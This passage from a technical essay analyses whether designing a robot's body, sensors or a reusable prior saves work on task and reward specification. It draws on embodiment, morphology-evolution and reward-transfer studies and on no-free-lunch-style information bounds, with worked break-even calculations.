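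Designers could instead write one table that translates compass directions into each square's labels. Four labels can be ordered in 24 ways, so the table takes about 555 bits for 121 squares. It works for every goal and breaks even at the fourth goal. The table is a prior that makes up for a badly arranged body, and it would be unnecessary if the body's actions were consistent.

Riegler, Polani and Steuber (2021), in *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density*, call a relabelled grid a "twisted world". They used a smaller, 5 by 5 grid with four goals. They also gave the agent scripts, fixed sequences of actions that run to the end without sensing, like a cat's final leap at its prey. When every decision carried a penalty, the agent had to use scripts to decide less often. The table gives the relevant information, in bits per decision, for the ordinary grid.

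| Goal | Decisions free | Decisions have a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any square on the northern edge | 0 | 0 |
| One corner | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Any square on a line through the centre | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The central square | 1.28 | 2.14 |

Scripts reduce the number of decisions an agent makes, but they can increase the information it needs. For example, an agent heading for a single square must know more exactly how far away the goal is when it uses scripts.

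Random relabelling made the first three goals harder but the central square slightly easier on average. To reach the centre, the agent needs all four directions about equally often, so consistent compass labels suit this goal badly. Riegler and colleagues point out that a "perfect twist", in which one label leads to the goal from every square, could even reduce a goal's difficulty to zero. But whoever arranges the labels would have to know the goal and rearrange them for the next one. Compass labels work well for the other three goals without being changed.

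### A body chosen without any tasks

Testing every candidate body on many tasks requires a reward and a trained policy for each task. *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution* (TAME; Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto, 2021) uses neither. It starts from the idea that a good body can reach many different states and does so predictably, which it measures with the mutual information between what the joints do and the state the body ends up in. Empowerment uses a similar quantity but maximizes it over actions, whereas TAME chooses actions at random and maximizes over bodies.

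The search goes through these steps:

1. It makes new bodies by adding or removing limbs on the best bodies so far, or by changing limbs and joints.
2. Each joint of a new body performs a randomly chosen movement, such as a steady push or a slow oscillation, and the simulator records the final state.
3. A neural network, q, learns to guess from the final state which movement each joint made.
4. Each body gets a score, and the process repeats.

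For a body with k joints and n possible movements per joint, the score is

k^λ × ( log n + (1/k) E[ log q(a | w′) ] )

where a is the combination of movements, w′ is the final state and E is the average over trials. Suppose an arm's joints can each push in four ways, so log n is two bits. If the network always identifies the movements with certainty, the second term is zero and the bracket equals 2. If the arm is stuck, the network can only guess, the second term is −2 and the score is zero. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the advantage of having more joints. Without it, the search would add limbs until the body became hard to control.

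Hejna and colleagues compared TAME with two versions of a search that used the rewards of the test tasks. All the searches had the same amount of simulated experience. After each search, they trained the best body separately on every test task. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better.

| Test tasks | TAME | Search with task rewards | Same, with pruning | Random body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
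| Running and jumping, cheetah-like body | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,034 | 975 |
| Running and jumping in a plane | 700 | 649 | 641 | 330 |
| Moving in four directions | 534 | 476 | 538 | 302 |
| Reaching for points | −0.1 | −117.5 | −131.5 | −40.7 |
| Pushing two boxes | −296 | −364 | −344 | −449 |

In four of the five settings, TAME matched or beat the searches that were given the tasks, allowing for random variation. It was also faster. For movement in a plane, it took 2.3 hours on two processor cores, compared with 3.9 hours on eight.

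But the searches with task rewards were weak baselines. They had only a few attempts at each task to train a policy for each body, and on the reaching tasks their bodies did worse than random ones. The results show that a search without tasks is a good choice when experience is scarce. With more experience, knowing the tasks might help much more.

TAME also requires people to specify some things. People chose the movements for step 2, and when Hejna and colleagues swapped the oscillations for steady pushes and vice versa, all the scores fell. The score for pushing boxes dropped from −296 to −432, not far above that of a random body. People also defined the final state as the position of the arm's tip for reaching and the positions of the boxes for pushing. A body that can move boxes predictably in many directions is well prepared for tasks about moving boxes, so this choice already builds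 in a good deal of information about the tasks.

### Bodies tested on new tasks

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a body that evolved in one environment helps with new tasks. Simulated animals evolved in three environments: flat ground, rough terrain, and rough terrain with a box to push to a target. Each animal learned from scratch how to move, and its reward at the end of training determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited its body but nothing it had learned.

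They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained each on eight other tasks, including patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball. The bodies that evolved with the box did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. When training was a fifth as long, the bodies from both kinds of rough terrain did better than those from flat ground on all eight.

Later generations also learned faster. After ten generations, reaching a given level of performance took half as long, even though selection was based only on the final reward. The bodies had become more stable and used less energy for their weight, which probably made them easier to control.

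This is good evidence that the same features of a body can help with several tasks. However, some of the test tasks, such as pushing a box up a slope, resembled the environments in which the bodies evolved. The designers had also restricted the search to symmetrical bodies, which are easier to balance, so part of the advantage that all the bodies shared came from the designers.

An evolutionary search trained about 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each, or 20 billion steps in total. If the resulting body let a robot learn each new task in 1 million steps instead of 5 million, it would take 5,000 tasks to recover those steps. Simulated steps cost far less than an engineer's time, though, so it could take far fewer tasks to recover the hours engineers spent on the search.

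### Trade-offs between tasks

A feature that helps with one task can get in the way of another. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) describes a search for one body that could rotate, flip, pick up, and hold objects, and hang from a bar. Each candidate body had a separate policy for each task. Its total score was the sum of its five task scores, each divided by a specialist body's score on that task.

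The best design did not change for most of the first 55 generations. Then bodies appeared that could do at least something on all five tasks. The highest-scoring one was better at flipping and picking up objects than earlier designs, but it rotated them more slowly and almost always dropped the hammer it was supposed to hold. After the team changed how much each task counted, a different body scored highest. It flipped a cube more often than the specialists and hung from the bar nearly as long. This was a single trial, but it shows that the choice of a shared body depends on the weight of each task. Designers who want one body for 50 chores have to choose those weights as part of the task distribution.

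A general body may also resemble one of the specialists. *MOCHA* (2026), a method for designing robots with several objectives, produced three specialist simulated cheetahs and one generalist. The generalist was similar to the height specialist in both shape and performance. The running specialist had short legs, which made it faster and saved energy.

### The same bodies with a simpler controller

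If a body does part of the controller's work, it should still perform reasonably well when its controller is very simple. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Task Reward* with 874 simulated soft robots, each made of up to 25 blocks, some of which stretch and shrink. Each robot had evolved for one of three tasks: walking on flat ground, carrying a box or going down stairs.

Zhang first scored each robot with a trained neural network that sensed the body at every step. The network was then replaced by a single wave, with no sensing at all. For a block at position (x, y), the controller sets the target length at time t to

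1 + 0.5 sin(2πft + px + qy + φ)

The same four numbers, f, p, q and φ, control every block, however many the robot has. Zhang ran three searches for each body, trying 48 random settings in each search and keeping the best, then averaged the three results.

Two walking robots scored almost the same with their trained networks, 10.58 and 10.60, but with the wave one scored 5.93 and the other 2.12. Across all the bodies, trained-network scores explained only 39% of the variance in wave scores for walking, 33% for carrying and 10% for the stairs. Nine geometric measurements, such as how spread out the moving blocks were, had almost no predictive value. Designers who choose bodies by their performance after full training may therefore overlook the ones that are easiest to control.

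But a body that suits one simple controller may not suit another. Zhang also tried a wave whose timing depended on each block's number in a list instead of its position. The two controllers ranked the bodies quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the pair of walking robots, the order reversed, with scores of 1.66 and 2.06. The saving therefore depends on both the body and the controller, so designers can't assign a body a value of s in the break-even formula until they have decided what kind of controller it will have.

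Bodies selected for doing well with a simple controller were not measurably better at coping with noisy sensors or broken actuators, and they did not work significantly better with small neural networks. But choosing such a body can reduce task reward very little. When Zhang took the bodies within 5% of the top task reward and picked the one that did best with the wave, the loss was at most 0.10 points. In six of eight cases, the chosen body also did better with a more complicated wave that was not used to choose it.

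Zhang scored the bodies only on the tasks they had evolved for. We therefore cannot learn from this study whether a body that is easy to control while walking is also easy to control while carrying a box, as a shared body would need to be.

### Sensors and the rewards a robot can compute

Sensors affect how easily one policy can work in several situations. *A good body is all you need* (Powers, Grindle and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to reach a lamp from four different starting positions. The robot had two light sensors, and two adjustable weights determined how their signals drove the wheels. Powers and colleagues tried 6,561 sensor arrangements, with 14,641 weight settings for each.

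With the best arrangement, which was asymmetrical, the robot reached the lamp from all four positions in 12% of the settings, compared with only 0.18% for a conventional symmetrical arrangement. No setting worked when both sensors were in the same place, because their signals were identical and did not indicate which side the lamp was on. A search that adjusted the sensors and weights together found solutions, but one that adjusted only the weights of the symmetrical robot never succeeded from all four positions.

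As that search progressed, it found arrangements that made the signals increasingly similar across the four starting positions, so one response could work for all of them. A good set of sensors therefore detects only the differences that matter. This was fairly simple for the lamp because the goal was always the same. With fifty chores, a detail that is irrelevant to wiping the counter may be essential for cooking.

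The policy also determines how much the sensors must distinguish. Pervan and Murphey (2020), in *Algorithmic Design for Embodied Intelligence in Synthetic Cells*, compare two policies that both lead to the corner of a small grid. One requires sensors that can distinguish three regions, and the other fifteen. Pervan and Murphey design robots no larger than a tenth of a millimetre, too small for a conventional processor, so they look for the simplest combination of sensors and actuators that still performs the task well.

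Rewards have sensing requirements too. Suppose two world states, w₁ and w₂, produce the same sensor readings with the same probabilities:

β(s | w₁) = β(s | w₂) for every reading s

Any score the robot computes from its current reading then has the same average in both states. If the chore's reward differs between w₁ and w₂, the robot cannot compute it on board. For instance, a robot without a temperature sensor may be unable to tell whether the soup is at 40°C or 70°C, so it can't reward itself for heating the soup to 70°C.

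A robot can sometimes use earlier sensor readings to fill in what its current ones don't show. If it felt a drawer slide open, it can infer that the drawer is open even if the camera can't see it. The reward is impossible to compute only if the whole history of readings can't distinguish between situations that should receive different rewards. During training, designers can also compute the reward in a simulation or laboratory, as with ManiSkill's drawer or the robot chef's kitchens. But once the robot is in someone's home, it can't check its work or learn a new chore using a reward that depends on something it can't determine from its readings.

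A shared sensor can directly reduce the work of designing rewards. With a temperature probe, the test for the soup takes one line of code, and similar lines work for roasting meat or checking the fridge. Without it, designers might have to train a vision system to judge each of these from steam, colour or other clues. If adding the probe takes 40 hours and saves five hours on each chore that depends on temperature, it takes eight such chores to recover the time. A kitchen robot may have fewer than eight, and the probe saves no time on its other chores.

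### From easier control to less work on rewards

The evidence for limbs and joints is less direct. On Polani's grid, the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, whether the actions have consistent or random labels. The policy takes about 140 more bits to specify when the labels are random, so the body with consistent labels greatly simplifies the policy but not the reward. Similarly, when Hejna and colleagues and Gupta, Savarese and colleagues tested their body designs on new tasks, every task still had its own reward.

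A body could still reduce the work on dense rewards. Suppose an untrained robot opens the drawer by chance only once in 100,000 attempts, so someone has to write a dense reward. If a gripper that slides easily over the handle raises the chance to one in 500, the success test may be enough. TAME favours bodies that reach many different states when they move at random, which makes them more likely to reach a goal by chance. But a robot with a more capable body can also find more ways to earn a reward without doing what people wanted, such as throwing a box instead of pushing it, and the designers would then have to add a term to the reward to prevent this.

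An experiment to measure the net effect could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose a standard arm and one or more arms intended for many tasks, and record the hours spent on designing each. They select 50 chores that played no part in the choice of arms.
2. They give every arm the same sensors, prior, learning algorithm and amount of training.
3. For each arm and chore, they first train the robot with only the success test as its reward.
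4. If the robot succeeds in fewer than 90% of attempts, an engineer revises the reward and trains it again, until it reaches 90% or a fixed time limit runs out.
5. They record the engineer's hours, the number of revisions and the length of the final reward in bits.
6. Other people, who do not know how much work went into each reward, watch the robot and check that it did the chore as intended.

Writing a reward for one arm would make it easier for an engineer to write the next, so a different engineer should write the reward for each arm, with the chore kept the same. A language model that starts afresh each time could replace the engineers at much lower cost. Researchers could then reliably count revisions and training runs, but not human hours. In a second round, they could keep the arm fixed and vary the sensors. Neither round would test whether a reward written for one arm also works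 on another.

Suppose the standard arm learned 10 of the 50 chores from the success test alone and a new arm learned 25. If a dense reward takes nine hours longer to design than a success test, the new arm would save 135 hours over the 50 chores, or 2.7 hours per chore. If the new arm took 400 hours to design, the hours saved at that rate would equal the hours spent after about 148 chores. But if it learned only the same 10 chores as the standard arm, though faster, and the other 40 needed just as much reward design, it would save training time but no reward design time.

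## Must rewards change when the body changes?

The break-even formula treats designing the body as one-time work, separate from the work on each chore. This is accurate only if designers can change one without redoing the other. If a new arm makes the old rewards useless, they must design all 50 rewards again, and those hours count as part of the work of replacing the arm.

### Goals and shaping terms

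Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Its reward might have four terms:

- 5 points when the cup is standing on the shelf;
- up to 1 point as the gripper approaches the cup;
- a penalty for the energy the motors use;
- a penalty for dragging its feet, if it has legs.

The first term is the goal. It refers only to the cup and the shelf, so designers can keep it when they replace the arm. The others are shaping terms, which help the robot learn or discourage bad ways of succeeding. They refer to the gripper, motors and feet, so they may need to change with the body. For chore i and body b, the reward is

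R(w, a) = Gᵢ(w) + Hᵢ,b(w, a)

where G is the goal and H is the shaping.

A shaping term can cause problems even when it still makes sense for the new body. Suppose lifting a cup earns five points and the energy penalty is 0.01 points per joule. A light arm that uses 50 joules to lift the cup loses half a point, but a heavy arm that uses 600 joules loses six, so the heavy arm's best policy is to rest its gripper beside the cup and never lift it. Hints of the form γΦ(w′) − Φ(w) can't cause this because they never change which policies are best, but they may stop helping if Φ was designed for the old arm.

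Goals don't always transfer either. The new robot may lack a sensor that the goal requires, or be unable to reach the shelf. A stronger robot may also pass the test in an unwanted way, such as by sweeping everything else off the shelf.

### Rewards fitted to one body

Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMoRe*, compared two simulated four-legged robots, or "ants", one with short legs and a bulky body and the other with long, slender legs. They added a term to the ant's standard reward, either for spinning, which encourages rolling, or for bouncing, which encourages jumping. The table gives the distance each ant travelled.

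| Body | Rolling reward | Jumping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 108.8 | 37.4 |
| Long legs | 5.1 | 59.9 |

The goal was the same in all four cases, but each body did better with a different shaping term. The long-legged ant kept tipping over when it tried to roll. Fang and colleagues chose these bodies and rewards to illustrate their hypothesis, so the experiment shows that the best shaping term can depend strongly on the body, but not how often it does.

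Their full system has a language model propose 25 bodies and five rewards, trains a policy for each of the 125 pairs, and then revises the best rewards and bodies in turn. It scores each robot by its performance divided by its volume. Designing new rewards produced higher scores than keeping a fixed reward on seven of eight tasks. The gain was 69% for the ant, 90% for a cheetah-like robot and 6% for a two-legged walker. A simple swimming robot did not benefit.

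A new reward may help because it fits the new body or because it is a better reward for any body. Fang and colleagues also tried new rewards on the standard bodies, which improved the score on seven of eight tasks and more than quadrupled the standard ant's score. Much of the gain may therefore come from better rewards rather than fit. They also observed that bodies which did well with the fixed reward often did well with other rewards, while poor bodies rarely improved.

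*Debate2Create* (2026) separates the two explanations more clearly by swapping bodies and rewards. One language-model agent proposes changes to a robot's body. A second agent criticizes the proposals and then writes four rewards for each revised body. For each task, the system searches 20 bodies and 80 rewards and trains a policy for every pair. It ranks them all by the same measure, the robot's distance from its starting point summed over time. The table gives this score for the best pair and for the swaps.

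| Robot | Old body, old reward | Old body, new reward | New body, old reward | New body, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14,886 | 17,402 | 42,773 | 47,084 |
| Cheetah | 21,251 | 22,195 | 26,266 | 28,517 |
| Hopper | 4,183 | 5,383 | 3,677 | 6,257 |
| Swimmer | 926 | 904 | 9,379 | 8,639 |
| Walker | 9,596 | 11,027 | 10,552 | 13,062 |

The agent wrote the new rewards for the new bodies, but these rewards also helped the old body on four of the five tasks. Subtracting the new reward's gain on the old body from its gain on the new one measures how much the fit between reward and body matters. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, this gives (6,257 − 3,677) − (5,383 − 4,183) = 1,380. The result is positive for every robot except the swimmer, whose new reward did worse than the old one on both bodies.

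Only the hopper gives clear evidence that a reward worked better on the body it was written for. For the ant, cheetah and walker, the difference is less than twice its standard error across five training runs. The ant's new reward also raised the score by a larger percentage on the old body (17%) than on the new one (10%).

Designers who kept the old reward would also have rejected the hopper's new body, because it did worse than the old one under that reward. With the new reward, it beat the original robot by 50%. Similarly, Zhang found that changing the controller changed which bodies looked best.

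The reward code shows one way that a reward can depend on a body. The walker's reward for progress is its forward speed multiplied by

tanh(0.6u + 0.4h), with h = exp(−((z − 1.15)/0.35)²)

where u is 1 when the torso is upright and z is the height of the torso. An upright walker with its torso at 1.15 metres gets full credit for its height. One that stands 35 centimetres taller and moves just as fast earns about 17% less for its progress. The formula would work for both if designers replaced 1.15 with each robot's own standing height.

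### One formula for 50 robots

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used this approach on a much larger scale. They trained a single policy to control 50 simulated robots: 31 bipeds, 15 quadrupeds and 4 hexapods. All 50 used the same 23-term reward formula. Two terms reward the robot for moving and turning at the requested speed, two reward it for staying up, and the other 19 penalize things like slipping feet, high torque and jerky movement.

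The formula adapts to each robot by using measurements of its body. The height penalty, for example, is proportional to

(h − h_nom)²

where h is the robot's current height and h_nom is its normal height. Penalties for joints and feet are averages, so a robot with more joints does not automatically lose more points. Each robot has its own resting joint positions and controller settings, but Bohlinger and Peters did not write 50 rewards.

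Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*, also average the effort penalty over joints. Their system adds and removes limbs while the robot learns to control them, and the reward formula stays the same throughout. Summing the effort instead would penalise a robot with 16 joints twice as much as one with eight for the same effort per joint, so the search could favour robots simply for having fewer joints. Dai, Wang and colleagues use the same formula for crawling on flat ground and for climbing two kinds of stairs.

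These results are strong evidence that even shaping terms can transfer between bodies, at least for walking. But all 50 robots in *Shape Your Body* had the same task, following speed commands. A reward formula for kitchen chores would have to work with different grippers as well as different legs.

Bohlinger and Peters also reused a value function, a network that estimates how much reward the policy will earn from a given state with a given body. After training, they froze the network and adjusted the robot's measurements to raise the estimate. Training on variations of one robot took seven to nine hours, and each design after that took one or two minutes. Their adapted versions of earlier methods needed a new training run for each starting design.

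The estimates were reliable only near the bodies used in training. In one test, the search started from random variations of the Go2, a four-legged robot. When the search could change the body freely, the predicted value rose from 2.4 to 6.2, but the robot's actual reward fell from 27.6 to 8.7. With a penalty on designs that differed too much from the standard Go2, the actual reward rose to 41.8. The value function also applies only to the reward it was trained on, so designers would need a new value function for a different task.

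Sharing a policy is harder than sharing a reward. On the standard Go2, the policy trained on all 50 robots scored 37.3, compared with 41.1 for a policy trained only on variations of the Go2. The gap was much larger for the MIT Humanoid (17.4 against 30.3) and for Golem, a six-legged robot (7.6 against 19.6). Both kinds of policy were trained with the same reward formula, so these gaps don't show that the reward had to change. The shared policy had to learn many bodies at once and got far less training on each one.

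### Task knowledge that moves between robots

Designers can also keep body-specific details out of what an agent learns about its tasks. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a simplified agent that has a position and a speed but no legs or joints. Their method has four stages:

1. The simplified agent trains on many tasks. It learns to infer from recent states and rewards what the current task is, and to choose a suitable command, such as a target speed.
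2. Separately, each real body trains its own low-level controller to follow such commands. The controller loses reward for missing the target and for using large actions.
3. The designers freeze what the simplified agent has learned and connect it to each controller.
4. A small extra network learns how long each robot needs to carry out a command.

Across four simulated robots, this method took 38 million steps of experience in total, compared with 160 million for an earlier method that learned tasks and control together. Its final tracking error was also at least 94.75% lower than that of the earlier methods tested.

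Meng and colleagues state three conditions for this kind of reuse:

- The goal must not depend on the body. "Reach this place" qualifies, but a goal defined by joint angles or motor commands does not.
- Rewards must measure the same kind of progress on every robot. They don't have to be numerically identical, but designers must normalize energy penalties and other terms that depend on the body. Otherwise the agent may learn about a particular robot's motors when it should be learning about the task.
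- A simplified agent must be able to represent the parts of the behaviour that matter for the task.

"The cup is on the shelf" meets the first condition. The third is harder to meet, because a moving point can represent walking across the kitchen but not how to grip a wet cup. Meng and colleagues limit the method to locomotion and exclude manipulation tasks that depend on how a particular body handles objects.

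### A body that moves to a new task

Dai and colleagues tested the reverse, reusing bodies for a new task. They evolved bodies for crawling, then used them as starting points for a robot that had to push a box. The new reward included terms for moving the box forward and staying close to it, and kept the same effort penalty.

When the search started from a crawler's body, it needed about 8 million steps to reach a set level of reward, compared with 32 million without that starting point. The final reward was also higher (4,823 against 3,463). With the same starting point, a standard algorithm needed 9 million steps instead of 44 million.

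A full crawler search takes 50 million steps. If the crawler were designed only for reuse on other tasks, and each task saved 24 million steps as pushing did, the total saving would exceed the steps used in the search by the third task. Dai and colleagues recommend reusing bodies with generally useful features, such as stable support, because a specialized body could restrict what the next search can find.

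As in the earlier tests of bodies on new tasks, people still had to write the new goal and the terms about the box.

### Fifty chores and four bodies

Suppose designers have N chores and go through K successive bodies. They need N reward designs if every reward works for all the bodies, and N × K if every reward must be designed separately for each body. For 50 chores and four bodies, that is 50 designs or 200.

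Most real cases probably fall in between. If each new body requires designers to redo a fraction q of the work on each reward, the total is equivalent to

N × [1 + q(K − 1)]

complete designs. With q = 0.2, this comes to 80 for the kitchen robot.

The table shows how much depends on what transfers. As before, a complete reward takes ten hours, including one for the success test. All the figures are invented for illustration.

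| What happens with each new body | Total hours for four bodies |
|---|---|
| Every reward works unchanged | 500 |
| Designers spend 20 hours measuring each body, and the rewards adapt | 580 |
| Designers spend two hours adjusting each reward | 800 |
| Only the success tests transfer | 1,850 |
| Nothing transfers | 2,000 |

*Shape Your Body* uses the approach in the second row. Designers write N rewards and K body descriptions, which is 54 pieces of work instead of 200. Making the rewards adaptable in this way would be well worth it if it took less than a few hundred extra hours.

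If a system like Eureka used 80 training runs to write each reward, 50 rewards would take 4,000 runs and 200 would take 16,000. Someone would also have to check each chore on each body, even if the reward hadn't changed. At two hours per check, 200 combinations would take 400 hours. A reusable reward model could reduce that time only if it were as accurate on new bodies as on the ones people had tested it on.

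The net time saved by designing a body also depends on how long the body is used. The arm in the earlier example takes 400 hours to design and saves 2.7 hours of reward design on each new chore. Suppose it replaces an older arm that already has rewards for 50 chores, and owners ask for 30 new chores a year.

| Work on each old reward | Total cost of the change, in hours | New chores to break even | Years to break even |
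|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 148 | 4.9 |
| 2 hours | 500 | 185 | 6.2 |
| 9 hours | 850 | 315 | 10.5 |

If the maker replaces the arm after five years, the maker only just recovers the time spent designing it when all the old rewards still work, and loses time in the other two cases. A body that designers expect to replace soon therefore has to save more time on each chore.

If rewards transfer to new bodies, designers can keep using them after the original body is replaced. Over four generations, they would spend 500 hours writing 50 rewards once and 1,600 hours designing an arm four times. The rewards would then be the design shared across generations, which supports the objection that rewards can be reused too.

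### Counting the edits

To find out how much of this work is really necessary, researchers could keep the chores fixed, change the body and count the changes each reward needs:

1. They choose 50 chores and tune a reward for each on a first robot, keeping the goal and the shaping terms in separate parts of the code.
2. They build several other robots, each of which differs from the first in one way, such as a longer arm, a heavier arm, a different gripper or a second arm. The sensors and learning algorithm stay the same.
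3. They train each new robot with the original rewards. If it succeeds in at least 90% of attempts and observers accept how it does the chore, they record zero edits.
4. Otherwise, an engineer revises the reward until the robot passes. They record the hours and whether each edit changed the goal, a number in a shaping term or the form of the term.
5. They train the first robot again with every revised reward.

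The last step is necessary because the new rewards in *RoboMoRe* and *Debate2Create* often helped the old bodies too. If an edit helps both robots equally, it only shows that the original reward could be improved. Only edits that the new robot needs and the first one doesn't should count towards q.

The type of edit matters as well as how many there are. If most edits change numbers such as heights and energy weights, designers can move those numbers into a description of each body and avoid most of the repeated work. The walking studies suggest this is often possible. It may be harder with grippers, because replacing fingers with a suction cup changes how the robot can hold a mug, and therefore which intermediate steps designers should reward.

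## How broad a reusable prior can be

A prior makes some tasks shorter to specify and others longer. A kitchen robot that tends to pull on whatever it grips needs little instruction to open drawers and fridge doors, but more to wipe the counter. The more strongly a prior favours certain tasks, the fewer tasks it can favour. This limits how much instruction it saves per task on average, and therefore how soon those savings make up for the work of creating a shared design.

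### Strength against breadth

Suppose there are 2ᵐ possible task specifications. If they are all equally likely, it takes m bits to pick one. A prior P instead gives each specification h its own probability P(h). An efficient code then uses about −log₂ P(h) bits for h, so likely specifications get short codes. The saving on h is the difference:

s(h) = m + log₂ P(h)

With eight specifications, each takes three bits without a prior. The table shows what one possible prior does to them.

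| Number of specifications | Probability of each | Bits with the prior | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 4 | −1 |

Raising 2 to the power of each saving gives 4 once, 1 once and ½ six times. These eight values add up to 8, so their average is 1. The average is 1 for any prior, because 2 to the power s(h) equals 2ᵐ × P(h), and the probabilities add up to 1.

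Few specifications can therefore have large savings. If a fraction f of them saved at least k bits each, they would contribute at least f × 2ᵏ to the average, so f can be at most 2⁻ᵏ. For example, at most one specification in 1,024 can save ten bits or more. The average saving, counting every specification equally, is never above zero, and in the table it is minus half a bit.

This limits the fraction of tasks a prior can help with, but their number can still be huge. If m is 1,020, a prior can save 400 bits on at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the specifications, which is still 2⁶²⁰ of them, far more than anyone could want. The difficulty is making the prior favor the right ones. A prior that gave each of 50 chores a probability of 1/50 would save about 1,014 bits on each, but its designers would first have to describe it. If the chores had nothing in common, that would take about 51,000 bits, as many as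 specifying them separately.

### The mean saving on real tasks

Real tasks are not equally likely. Let D(h) be the probability that the next task has specification h. Averaging s(h) over D gives

mean saving = m − H(D) − KL(D‖P)

H(D), the entropy of the task distribution, is −Σ D(h) log₂ D(h). It is the average number of bits needed to specify the next task to someone who knows D exactly. KL(D‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ D(h) log₂ [D(h)/P(h)]. It is the average number of extra bits designers need because their code fits P instead of D. It is zero if D and P are the same and positive otherwise.

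With m = 1,020, H(D) = 600 and KL(D‖P) = 20, the mean saving is 400 bits. The table shows how this saving changes as the prior fits the tasks less well, and how many tasks it takes to offset the 1,000 bits used to design the prior.

| KL(D‖P) | Mean saving | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 220 | 200 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 50 |
| 470 | −50 | never |

Broadening a prior does not by itself reduce the mean saving much. Suppose D is spread evenly over 2⁶⁰⁰ specifications. If the designers extend the range to a thousand times as many and adjust the prior to match, H(D) rises by only about ten bits and the mean saving falls from 400 bits to 390. The broader prior may also take more bits to describe, but a prior that fits D poorly can reduce the saving far more.

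Tasks can also change after the designers have finished. Suppose the robot's owner starts wanting help with gardening instead of cooking. If H(D) stays at 600 but KL(D‖P) rises to 470, the prior adds 50 bits per task, and no number of such tasks will make up for the bits used to design it. If the change comes after ten kitchen tasks, the prior has already saved 3,000 bits overall, and it takes 60 gardening tasks to cancel that gain.

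Designers can limit these losses by adding one bit to each specification to show whether it uses the prior's code or the plain m-bit code. No task then loses more than one bit. This can help a lot when savings vary between tasks. If the average saving of −50 bits comes from half the tasks saving 400 bits and the other half losing 500, the extra bit raises the average to 199 bits. A robot's arm or a learned habit is harder to switch off for a single task than a code is.

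### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

Several published theorems set similar limits, and it matters what each one averages over. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem for search, published by Wolpert and Macready in 1997. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) reviews it and the disputes that followed. A search algorithm looks for a good value of an objective function f by testing one point after another, without repeating any. If every possible f counts equally, all such algorithms do equally well on average.

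For instance, suppose a robot can try three grips, and each either works or fails, giving eight possible patterns. Whichever two different grips the robot tries, it succeeds at least once in six of the eight patterns.

Wolpert also averages over all possible distributions of f and gets the same result, so knowing only that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't help in choosing an algorithm. Under a particular distribution, an algorithm's performance is the average of its results on all functions, weighted by each function's probability. An algorithm therefore does well if it suits the functions that are likely to occur. In the mean-saving formula, KL(D‖P) measures how far a prior falls short of suiting those functions.

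A related theorem covers learning from labelled examples. Wolpert compares cross-validation, which picks the learning method that did best on data held back from training, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that did worst. The two do equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible functions, with each function counted equally. Yet nobody would choose anti-cross-validation, so Wolpert concludes that scientists rely on an assumption about the world that no one has yet put into mathematical form.

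### The Famine of Forte

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, limits the number of problems on which an algorithm can do well. The algorithm searches a finite space Ω for any member of a target set T, with help from an information resource F, such as a training set or a fitness function. Let p be the share of the space that T occupies, which is also the chance that a random guess succeeds. Let q be the algorithm's average chance of success per guess. For any fixed algorithm, the proportion of problems on which q reaches a level q_min is at most

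p / q_min

If 100 of a million elements are targets, p is 1/10,000, and an algorithm can succeed half the time on at most one problem in 5,000. An algorithm gains b bits over random guessing when q is 2ᵇ times p, which is possible for at most 2⁻ᵇ of the problems. With a single target among 2ᵐ elements, this is the limit derived above for priors.

Montañez writes that these results "do not depend on any distributional assumptions" and presents this as an answer to critics who say real problems are not uniformly distributed. As a count of problems, the result is correct however real problems are distributed. But it counts every pairing of a target set with an information resource once, which is the same as averaging over the pairings uniformly. The proof also draws the target sets uniformly at random. For any fixed F, the average of q over all target sets is p, and Markov's inequality then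 limits how often q can reach q_min.

We therefore can't infer from the bound how often an algorithm will succeed in practice. If 99% of a robot's tasks come from the small favourable set, it will do well on 99% of its tasks. Montañez acknowledges that an algorithm can perform better on average if the true distribution gives more weight to problems that suit it.

A later theorem in the same paper includes the real distribution:

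q ≤ [ I(T; F) + KL(P_T‖U_T) + 1 ] / log₂(1/p)

I(T; F) is the mutual information between targets and resource. P_T is the real distribution of target sets, and U_T is the uniform one. The earlier example has one target among 2¹⁰²⁰ specifications and an entropy of 600 bits, so the divergence is 1,020 − 600 = 420 bits. With no information about the current task, q is at most 421/1,020, or about 41%. This limit is very loose, because if the 2⁶⁰⁰ tasks are equally likely, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. If an instruction supplies the missing 600 bits, the limit rises above 100% and no longer restricts q.

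Montañez also concludes that no fitness function can be "one-size-fits-all". With one fixed fitness function and one target per problem, an algorithm can reach a success rate of q_min for at most 1/q_min targets, however large the space. For example, a kitchen robot with one fixed reward and no other instruction could reach a 50% success rate on at most two of 50 chores that require different behaviour. Reusable reward models are still possible because they take an instruction as input and so give a different reward for each chore.

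### Bias and expressivity

*The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (Lauw, Macias and colleagues, 2019) uses the same framework to study how flexible an algorithm can be. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target set as its success rate on that set, averaged over the information it might receive, minus p. The biases add up to zero over all target sets of a given size, with each set again counted equally.

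They define expressivity as the entropy of the algorithm's guesses, averaged over the same information. It is high if the guesses spread over much of the space and low if the algorithm keeps returning to a few favourites. Their trade-off is

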